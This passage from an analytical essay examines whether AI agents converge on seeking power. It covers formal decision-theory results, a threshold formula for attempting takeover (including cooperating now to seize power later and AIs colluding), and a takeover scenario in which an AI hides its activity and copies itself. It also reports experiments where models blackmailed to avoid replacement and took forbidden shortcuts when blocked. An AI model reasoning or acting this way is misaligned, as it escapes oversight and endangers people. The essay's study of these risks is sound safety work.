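Gallow's result is about which choice better serves an agent's present desires, so it is compatible with the claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational.

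### Having more choices later

In another of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent's values for them come from the same distribution. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that the agent should wait on the first day.

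Gallow distinguishes two ways of making this decision. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and decides its next step accordingly, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, which is usually better. Both kinds of agent favour acts that lead to more choices, although the size of the bias may differ between them in other decisions.

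### Why not resources or survival?

An agent biased towards having more choices can be biased towards risking death. In the game of Russian roulette described earlier, playing can lead to more choices than exiting safely. Gallow finds that, if nothing else favours either move, a resolute agent with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play than to exit. A sophisticated agent is more likely to exit than a resolute one, but it has the same kind of bias.

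An agent with random desires has no particular preference for worlds in which it survives, just as it has none for worlds with a lot of paperclips. Anyone who wants to live should exit, but a plan chosen at random is more likely to begin with playing, because more plans begin that way.

For a similar reason, Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better cognition. These sometimes lead to more choices, but they can also lead to fewer or make the future harder to predict. In a discussion of his paper, Gallow says that two opposing biases affect power-seeking plans. An agent is more likely to choose a power-seeking plan because there are more such plans, but less likely because they leave more to chance. He has no idea which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

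However, he finds no bias towards resources partly because of his third condition, that the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose an agent on a long road cares only about where it ends up. It can move one metre in either direction on foot, or one kilometre by bicycle. If the value of each spot is independent of the others, the bicycle doesn't help on average, because the agent has two possible destinations with or without it.

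But under most familiar ends, similar outcomes have similar values. An agent that wants paperclips values a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Suppose the spots a metre away are practically as good as each other, and each of the two distant spots has an independent, even chance of being better than those nearby. The chance that the bicycle can take the agent somewhere better is then three in four. The bicycle has this advantage because its destinations differ more than those within walking distance, even though there are no more of them.

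So resources can be useful to most agents even if they don't increase the number of options. Gallow defends his distribution as the most natural one he could think of, and asks critics who reject it to propose another. The bicycle example suggests that a better distribution would make similar worlds similar in value. Under that distribution, getting a bicycle would still take time, and an agent would need to know how much.

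Even the biases Gallow does find are convergent only in a weak sense. He counts an act as a convergent means if an agent choosing among n acts would choose it with a probability above 1/n. As he points out, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. If an agent has a thousand possible acts and one is twice as likely as the average, the agent will still choose something else 99.8 per cent of the time.

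### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney compares the positions an agent can reach. From any position, each plan the agent could follow assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*, and treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

He defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent with a randomly generated utility function has to choose between two positions, and some definition of power ranks one of them higher. Power in that sense is:

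- *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other one;
- *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position;
- *absolutely convergent* if the agent always chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

"Always" means under every probability distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. If the agent is indifferent between the two positions, it picks one at random.

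"A wider range" could mean several things, and Tarsney considers four of them.

| Kind of power | When the first position has more power than the second | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the second offers, and others as well | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would have more power by inclusion if one relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
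| Permuted interiority | It would have more power by interiority if one relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

Lotteries over three outcomes can be pictured as points in a triangle whose corners stand for the outcomes. The closer a point is to a corner, the more likely that outcome is. The lotteries available from a position form a shape in the triangle. An agent's utility function determines the direction in which lotteries get better, and the agent prefers the available lotteries farthest in that direction.

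Suppose one position lets the agent have either of the first two outcomes, so its shape is the side of the triangle between those two corners. A second position lets the agent have any of the three outcomes, so its shape is the whole triangle. One-third of agents like the third outcome best, so they do better in the second position and choose it. The other two-thirds do equally well in both positions and choose at random, so half of them also pick the second. In total, two-thirds of agents choose the second position.

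We can infer little about decisive reasons from strict convergence. In this example, two-thirds of agents choose the more powerful position, but only a third have decisive reason to. If reaching it took even a little effort, the indifferent agents would all stay where they were, and at most a third would choose more power.

Interiority gives a much stronger result. If one shape lies entirely inside another, with a gap all the way round, an agent can take any lottery in the smaller shape, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and get a better lottery that is still in the larger shape. This holds whatever the agent's preferences, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, and Tarsney has excluded such agents.

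### How much an agent would pay for power

Interiority therefore gives every agent with any preferences a reason to choose the more powerful position, and the reason is decisive if nothing counts against it. Tarsney also proves that any such agent would accept some risk to reach that position, but not how much.

Suppose an agent can now give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. From a more powerful position, it could give any one of them a 60 per cent chance, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. But while trying to reach that position, the agent might get stuck with its worst outcome.

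An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 can expect 0.5 in its present position and 0.6 in the better one, so it should accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 can expect 0.75 in its present position and 0.8 in the better one, so it should accept a risk of only up to about 6 per cent.

If the better position raised the chance to just 50.2 per cent, with 24.9 per cent for each of the others, these limits would fall to about 0.4 and 0.13 per cent. Tarsney's proposition holds for both improvements. It shows that every agent has some reason to gain power, but whether that reason is decisive depends on the agent's utilities, the size of the improvement and the risk.

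Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems might want power to some extent, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. A state, for instance, can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

### When the outcomes are different

Tarsney admits that real options will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices rule out some possibilities that others leave open. He therefore also considers relabelling the outcomes, so that one position can count as more powerful than another even if it can't produce the same outcomes.

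Relabelling makes the results weaker. In one of his examples, going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries:

- a 1/3 chance of outcome 1, 1/2 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3;
- a 1/6 chance of outcome 1, 2/3 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3.

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two lotteries from going down. So going down offers a copy of what going up offers, plus a second lottery. But agents will go up if they prefer outcome 1 and down if they prefer outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery makes outcome 2 even more probable, which appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

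Permuted interiority makes an agent more likely to choose the more powerful position, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one position gives outcome 3 a probability of 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. A second position lets the agent choose any lottery that gives outcome 1 a probability of at least 60 per cent. Swapping outcomes 1 and 3 in the first position's lottery puts it well inside the second position's range. If the utilities of the outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about 60 per cent of agents will choose the second position. But an agent that wants only outcome 3 will choose the first, because the second offers at most a 40 per cent chance of it.

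### Positions that nobody can rank

Tarsney proves that, given only his assumptions, no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two branches of a decision tree. In the first, the agent can remove one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

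Suppose the agent values one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1. In the first branch, it removes the bad outcome and has an expected value of 1. In the second, some chance of the bad outcome remains, so its expected value is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. It therefore prefers the first branch.

Suppose the agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It can expect only 1/2 in the first branch, because it can't remove both worthless outcomes. It prefers the second branch, where it can expect 3/5.

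An observer who is almost sure the agent is of the first kind should expect it to take the first branch, and one who is almost sure it is of the second kind should expect it to take the other. Both observers can meet Tarsney's conditions, as long as neither knows which outcome is the odd one out. A measure of power that ranks either branch higher will therefore mislead one of them.

Tarsney explains that the branches offer different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to protect itself against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please mainly wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely. An observer who knows only that an agent wants power can't tell which kind it wants.

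The calculation extends to agents in between. If we rescale an agent's utilities so that the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m, the first branch is worth (1 + m)/2 and the second is worth 3/5 + m/5. The agent therefore prefers the first branch whenever m is above 1/3. If the outcomes' original utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents prefer the first branch.

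Gallow's three conditions would also settle this case if applied to an agent that cares only about which of the three outcomes it gets. They make m as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, so at least half of agents would have an m above 1/3 and prefer the first branch. The incompleteness in this example therefore arises because Tarsney allows lopsided distributions. Anyone who wants a more definite prediction has to claim more knowledge of how agents get their ends.

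### A disagreement about power?

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis contains an important truth, while Gallow calls it mostly false but with "grains of truth". Much of their disagreement comes from meaning different things by power and survival.

Gallow had definitions of power in mind when he warned against claims that are true by definition. Tarsney replies that his own definitions don't depend on an agent's particular ends, and that elementary results can still be interesting. His results show that agents would give something up for power, and they cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. For example, a destroyed agent has only one lottery available to it. If it could have produced the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, surviving gives it more power by inclusion.

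Tarsney says this requires some idealisation, and Gallow's grand worlds show how much it requires. An agent that is alive and idle is in a different world from one that no longer exists, and it might prefer not to exist. More generally, if the description of an outcome includes how the agent reached it, two different acts can never lead to the same outcome. Then no set of lotteries can include another, so inclusion and interiority never apply.

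The question is therefore how finely an agent distinguishes outcomes. Tarsney's coarser outcomes suit a machine that cares only about the final number of paperclips, but they suit people less well, because most people care a great deal about how they spend their lives.

The two approaches give similar answers in simple cases. If an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among ten outcomes, Gallow's bias towards having more choices also makes it likely to stay on. Gallow doesn't call this a bias towards survival, because in Russian roulette the same bias favours risking death. Tarsney's definitions don't rank playing against exiting in that game, because neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's. Exiting guarantees survival, while every plan that begins with playing involves at least a one in six chance of death.

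Power in either author's sense need not be power over other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each can get whatever toppings they like, so all are as powerful as possible. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

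Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would find resources much easier to acquire than humans do. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that acquiring resources has only small drawbacks for an agent is assuming something about its desires. This seems right about effort or moral scruples, but not about every drawback. If an agent needs a tool to finish its task and can make it in a second instead of a year, it gives up less of almost anything else it might have done with the time, and an observer can know this without knowing the agent's ends.

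### Whether trained systems have random ends

Treating an agent's ends as randomly chosen represents an observer's ignorance of those ends. It doesn't describe the process that produced the agent, and an observer who learns something about that process should take it into account. Someone who receives an unlabelled parcel might think it equally likely to contain any of a hundred things, but should stop thinking so after learning that it came from a bookshop.

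Developers know much more than this about the systems they build. Gallow supposes only for the sake of argument that an undesigned agent's desires are random, and he calls for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Tarsney stresses that he hasn't argued that the ends of real AI agents will be anything close to random. Those agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power, or values close enough to people's that it would be harmless for them to have power.

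*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a large language model gets most of its values from the people whose writing it learned from. If so, its ends are far from random. An agent whose values were assigned to outcomes at random would be as likely to want everyone dead as to want everyone well, whereas human writing strongly favours the second. But this doesn't show that such systems will avoid seeking power, since people also write about ambition and conquest, and developers then train models to succeed at particular tasks.

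The paper also claims that the many values in these texts can't be reduced to a single utility function. This makes it harder to use Gallow's and Tarsney's results as predictions, because both assume an agent that maximises expected utility. A system with many competing values might act consistently enough in some situations for the results to be a good approximation, but one would have to check.

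Even if training doesn't work as intended, developers may still know something about what a system wants. Training can fail and still leave ends closely related to the intended ones, as it did with the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. This weakens one possible defense of the convergence thesis, which is that developers who can't tell what a system wants should perhaps treat its ends as random and start from what most possible systems would want.

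*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends convergence by arguing that people are a liability to an agent trying to secure any goal, but it concedes to Gallow that random desires produce only biases and that the size of those biases is an open question. Tarsney suggests calculating how likely a random agent would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. He says the hard part is justifying the assumptions about the agent's utilities and about how bad failure would be.

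## Whether greater capability makes the reason decisive

Acquiring resources can be slow, risky or unpleasant, and these drawbacks often outweigh the benefits. Defenders of the convergence thesis can reply that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources faster, fail less often and find more uses for what it gained. A reason that is weak for a person could then be decisive for a machine with the same ends.

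The milk agent shows that this can happen. At its original speed, it needed ten minutes for the trip and fifty to earn extra money, so it did better by going straight to the shop. If it becomes twenty times as fast at both, the trip takes half a minute and earning the money takes two and a half. Going straight to the shop then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 99.5, or about 94.5, while earning the money first has an expected utility of 97. The agent should now earn the money first, although its preferences haven't changed. The best plan changes once the agent is slightly more than ten times its original speed.

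But greater capability can also remove the reason. If the faster agent were also so good at bargaining that its coins had a 99 per cent chance of covering the price, going straight to the shop would be worth about 98.5, and it should again ignore the extra money. Resources often make up for a lack of skill, so an agent that becomes more skilled may need fewer of them.

### Which drawbacks shrink

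Even if, as Gallow says, a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, delay matters to agents with very different desires. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their book on superintelligence, points out that a plan that takes a week leaves less opportunity for something to go wrong than one that takes 100 years. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the longer plan has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving to the end, while the shorter one is almost certain to. An agent that wants its plan to succeed therefore has reason to care about delay, whatever the plan is for.

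An agent that prefers success to failure has more reason to attempt something when it is more likely to succeed. An observer can know that greater skill makes success more likely without knowing what the agent wants.

Gallow's point still holds for agents with scruples. An agent that minds breaking promises will still mind if it can break one in a second. Greater capability reduces the drawbacks that come from delay and failure, but it doesn't directly reduce those that come from what the agent would have to do.

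Greater capability may make power easier to get, but it also improves the agent's alternatives. Someone clever enough to carry out an elaborate fraud could probably earn a good salary, and a machine that could seize a power station might be able to earn the money to buy electricity. To show that a more capable agent has decisive reason to seek power, one therefore has to compare seeking power with what the agent could achieve by cooperating.

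### A threshold for seeking power

Suppose an agent can either try to seize power or continue to cooperate. Let w be the value to the agent of a successful attempt, f the value of a failed one and d the value of cooperating, which is the default. Let p be the chance of success. These values cover everything the agent cares about, including anything it would have to do along the way. Trying is better than cooperating when

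pw + (1 − p)f > d.

If w is greater than f, this is the same as

p > (d − f)/(w − f).

If failure is worth 0 (f) and success is worth 1 (w), an agent for which cooperating is worth 0.2 should try whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent, while one for which cooperating is worth 0.9 needs a chance above 90 per cent. Two equally capable agents, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, could therefore have decisive reasons to do opposite things because cooperating is worth more to one than to the other.

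If w is no greater than d, no degree of capability makes the reason decisive, because even guaranteed success would leave the agent no better off than cooperating. Thorstad suggests that most people are in this position when it comes to ruling the world. They don't expect to succeed, but they also find the prospect unappealing.

Greater capability can raise the value of success (w) and of cooperation (d), as well as the chance of success (p). Suppose success is worth 1, cooperation 0.9 and failure nothing. If the agent becomes able to get twice as much from either success or cooperation, w rises to 2 and d to 1.8, so the threshold for p stays at 90 per cent. But if other people take all the extra benefit of its cooperation, d stays at 0.9 and the threshold falls to 45 per cent. The agent's choice can therefore depend as much on how others treat it as on how capable it is.

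An agent whose abilities are growing can also cooperate now and try to seize power later. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and permanent cooperation 0.2. If an attempt today has a 30 per cent chance of success, trying today is better than never trying. But if the agent expects a 90 per cent chance of success next year, and an 80 per cent chance of still being able to try by then, waiting is worth at least 0.72. The agent then has decisive reason to cooperate for now, even though it plans to seize power.

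### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no position could be better for it. This holds for both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents, although they disagree about many lesser kinds of power. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

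Tarsney concludes that agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would usually find it tempting. The exceptions are agents that already expect a very desirable outcome without seeking power and agents that would have to give up a lot to seek it.

An example with three outcomes shows how much the default matters. Suppose an agent's utilities for the outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescaled so that its favourite is worth 1 and its least favourite 0. The agent gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. If the default is poor, cooperating makes all three outcomes equally likely. If the default is good, cooperating gives the agent's favourite an 80 per cent chance and each of the others 10 per cent.

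| Chance of success | Agents that should try, given the poor default | Agents that should try, given the good default |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None |
| 50% | Half | None |
| 70% | All | None |
| 85% | All | Half |
| 95% | All | All |

A better default protects against agents with a moderate chance of success, but not against agents that are almost certain to succeed. The capability argument is right that, as the risk of failure disappears, any agent that could do better than its default should try. An agent that could not do better still has no reason to try. For example, an agent that likes two of the three outcomes equally, and can already rule out the third, would gain nothing from absolute power.

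Tarsney is much less confident about a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky, and it can rule out things that some agents want, such as a quiet private life. He also points out that precise probabilities may matter little for safety, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A claim about what agents are likely to do can therefore justify precautions without showing that any particular agent has decisive reason to seek power.

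### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an influential argument about power-seeking AI in 2021. In a later essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. He now describes three sets of conditions that an AI would normally have to meet before it "goes rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended:

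- *Agency.* The AI has to make plans, act on them and carry them through. It also has to consider a plan that involves going rogue. People often fail to meet conditions like these, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't.
- *Motivation.* The AI has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.
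- *Incentives.* Given all its options and everything it cares about, going rogue has to be the AI's rational choice.

Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet or nearly meet the conditions on agency and motivation, because a good artificial assistant or employee has to make plans and care about results. He is much less sure that such systems would have sufficient incentives.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but even if she does, she will have to leave the country and live under a false identity. He thinks her choice depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

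Suppose getting away with the money is worth 1, getting caught is worth 0 and keeping her job is worth 0.6. Taking the money is then the better choice only if her chance of success is above 60 per cent. If she also counts the dishonesty as a loss of 0.2, whether or not anyone catches her, the chance must be above 80 per cent. If she counts it as a loss of 0.5, she should stay honest even if she is certain to succeed.

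Carlsmith concludes that developers could shape an AI's options as well as its motives, without having to make either perfectly safe. People usually prevent crime in a similar way, both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### When takeover is easy

Much of the earlier literature on AI risk imagines a superintelligence with what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith says the classic argument works best on a slightly stronger assumption, that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

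If takeover is easy, p in the formula is close to 1 and the AI can ignore the possibility of failure. If there are many routes to takeover, the AI can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it objects to doing, so its objections no longer lower w. It should then try as long as w is greater than d, which means it prefers having taken over to its best alternative, even if only slightly.

Having an easy route to takeover is a different advantage from having many routes, though Carlsmith expects the two often to go together. If an AI were certain to succeed by deception but had no other way to take over, an aversion to deception could stop it. Some researchers worry that a clever enough AI would find a way to mislead people that it didn't consider lying. Carlsmith replies that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions could give it many, including one against taking over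 at all, which would make it much harder for the AI to find a route that none of them blocked. But this reply assumes that developers can instil such inhibitions reliably.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve computer security and monitor the new system. Competing developers would probably have powerful systems too.

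These other systems might also join in. Suppose an AI has a 4 per cent chance of taking over alone, and cooperating with people is worth 0.05 to it. It shouldn't try alone. Ten such AIs working together might have a 90 per cent chance, but they would have to share the gains. If a tenth of the power is worth a tenth as much to each of them, each can expect 0.09 from trying, which is better than cooperating with people. Working together lowers w but can raise p by proportionally more. However, every AI whose help is needed has to be willing to go rogue, and they have to reach an agreement that each can trust.

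### Ends that look modest

Bostrom argued in 2014 that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats. He added that people might be threats and are certainly made of matter the AI could use. In one version of his paperclip example, the AI has the goal of making just one paperclip, and it takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded.

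By the threshold formula, the AI in the paperclip case can have decisive reason to check again, but only if takeover is almost free of risk. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made its paperclip, and that someone would destroy the paperclip if a takeover failed. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares base a different argument on an AI with many preferences, rather than one obsessed with one paperclip. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which is best served by people being happy, alive and free. Some of these preferences would be open-ended, so the AI could always use more resources. For example, if each of a hundred preferences had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance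 of having at least one would be 99.4 per cent. An AI could therefore have unlimited use for resources even if most of its goals were modest.

They also argue that such an AI would want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, because the rival could take some of the resources or even destroy the first one. Since the AI doesn't control when a rival might appear, it might have to act before it was ready. In their account, the AI hides its activities, secretly copies itself elsewhere, builds infrastructure that doesn't depend on people and then removes people's ability to interfere, none of which requires it to hate anyone.

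But an open-ended preference can be weak. Suppose an AI has many limited preferences, worth 99 in total, and one open-ended preference. Cooperation would satisfy all the limited preferences and provide one unit of resources for the open-ended one, which adds 1. A successful takeover would also satisfy the limited preferences but provide 1,000 units of resources. A failed takeover would be worth nothing.

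If every unit of resources adds 1, success is worth 1,099 and cooperation 100, so the AI should try if its chance of success is above about 9 per cent. If instead the first unit adds 1 and each tenfold increase after that adds another 1, success is worth 103 and cooperation is still worth 100, so the chance has to be above about 97 per cent. The AI could always use more resources in both cases, but the risk it should take depends heavily on how much value the extra resources add.

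Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence's chance of success would exceed even the higher threshold. They could also deny that cooperation is as reliable as the example assumes, since people might shut the AI down or build a rival. These are reasons to expect a high p or a low d, but neither follows from the AI having some open-ended preferences.

### How much power?

An agent may have decisive reason to acquire some power without having decisive reason to take control of everything. The claim that matters most for AI risk, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An AI that lawfully earned money to buy more computers would be evidence that agents pursue resources, but not evidence for this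 much stronger claim.

Lawful ways of gaining power can make a takeover less attractive. Suppose an AI's present position is worth 0.8, and a takeover has an 83 per cent chance of success, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The AI should attempt a takeover rather than stay as it is. But if it could lawfully earn more computing power and be certain of reaching a position worth 0.85, it should do that instead.

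One informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from the claim that developers will soon deploy many *misaligned* agents, meaning agents with goals that people would find undesirable. Thorstad replies that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to collect keys in order to open chests, but it learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. But he thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad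 asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, citing the harm to people.

This suggests that greater capability might make catastrophic misunderstandings less likely, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would care about what it understood. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could explain very well why people shouldn't be harmed and still be unmoved by the explanation. A system's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how it would behave given the opportunity.

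Cappelen and colleagues argued that humanity would have serious difficulty surviving extremely powerful AI. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) raises a related objection, that they had not shown such systems would come into destructive conflict with people. It compares the systems to states that seek power without destroying all their competitors.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this general point but doubt that the comparison with states is reassuring. States deter each other because they can damage each other, and people may be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. The threshold formula supports this concern, because a good default offers much less protection when failure is almost as good for the AI. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.9 and success is worth 1. If failure is worth 0, the AI should try only if its chance of success is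 above 90 per cent. If people can do so little to it that failure is worth 0.85, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI systems may exist in hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. These conditions would make cooperation worth less to many systems, depending on what they want. An AI that wanted only to cure diseases might welcome being replaced by a better model.

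They divide the problem into three estimates: how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With invented probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the result is 3 per cent. That would be enough for their purposes, because instrumental convergence is only one of several reasons they give to doubt that alignment will succeed. They don't need to show that most capable agents would have decisive reason to disempower humanity.

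### Power for oneself and power over others

An agent can gain power without taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example of easygoing friends, each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and this doesn't reduce the power of the others.

Suppose instead that two friends insist on different toppings for a pizza that can have only one, and they toss a coin to decide, so each topping has a 50 per cent chance. If one friend finds a way to raise their own topping's chance to 90 per cent, the other's falls to 10 per cent. Their power is *rival*, because one can gain it only at the other's expense. If the pizzeria can put a different topping on each half, and neither friend minds what the other eats, their power is no longer rival.

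Greater capability could make an AI's power conflict more or less with people's, depending on what each side wants and what it can do to the other. An AI that invented a cheaper source of energy might increase its own power and everyone else's. An AI that wanted all the available energy would leave people with less, however much it produced. Even if an AI's ends needed few resources, people's ability to shut it down or build a competitor could threaten those ends, so it might have reason to take that ability away. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends without cost, there is no general reason to think an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

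The friends' power also depends on their willingness to go along with each other. If one of them tried to take control of every order, the others might become less agreeable. Similarly, an AI that people trusted enough to grant most of its requests could lose much of its power by trying to take more.

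## What the conduct of AI agents shows

When an AI agent takes something that its instructions put off limits, whatever led it to do so prevailed over the instructions in that case. One such case can't show how strong the tendency is, because nobody knows what would have stopped the agent. To find out, experimenters have to vary the agent's reasons not to acquire things, for example by penalizing acquisition, forbidding it, or assigning a task that doesn't require it. If agents then acquire less, other considerations can outweigh their tendency to acquire. If they acquire just as much, the tendency may be decisive across those situations, or it may be a habit that has little to do with reasons. Experimenters can help separate these two explanations by making a resource or option useless for the agent's goals, since an agent that reasons from its goals should then stop pursuing it.

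### Early cases

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 language models in fictional companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. The experimenters gave each model a harmless business goal, then either threatened to replace it with a newer model or had the company change direction in a way that conflicted with the goal. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to malicious acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when nothing else would save their position or their goal. Willison's blog post of the same name quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier, similar test. Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail the engineer.

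*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic attributed this conduct to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. But the experimenters had removed the harmless ways to achieve the assigned goal. In the threshold formula, cooperating did almost nothing for that goal, so even a weak reason to misbehave could have prevailed.

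*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with experiments of this sort. Misconduct is rare, so researchers often adjust a scenario until it appears. Suppose they do this with a scenario that contains a threat, and then remove the threat. Misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they had picked a version in which misconduct happened to be high.

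### Seven tasks with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the conditions much more carefully. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's budget is too small to keep its cloud service running at full speed. The agent can adjust the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the approval the finance rules require.

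Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the number of runs with shortcuts for each condition, calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
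| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, critical and with existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rule, official route open | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents used a helpful shortcut in 17 runs when they had permission, in 4 when a clear rule forbade it, and in 1 when the shortcut was made useless. A tendency that is this easily reduced is not decisive in ordinary conditions. Even with permission, agents left a useful shortcut unused in more than nine out of ten runs. They could nearly always finish by the official route, and Raz's principle about plans suggests that an agent with one adequate plan has little reason to add another.

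The last row of the table is less reassuring, because agents took the shortcut about nine times as often when the official route was blocked, although the rule still forbade it. Some agents apparently obeyed the rule when they had an alternative but broke it when they needed the shortcut. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most runs ended without a shortcut, but this doesn't always show restraint, because some agents may have been unable to find one or make it work.

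In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and three of the tasks, agents facing a blocked route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agents of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the route was blocked. The reminder added no new rule, so the agents had probably overlooked the existing one or given it too little weight. The reporting option gave them a better alternative to the shortcut.

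Agents given the same tasks and tools also behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. This fits Turner's point that claims about convergence depend on an AI's psychology.

### Taking more than the task needs

An agent might also acquire more than it needs when nothing prevents it. For example, an agent told to create a computer account with limited access might give itself full control of the machine while doing so. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for this in *SysAdmin* by having seven models administer a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

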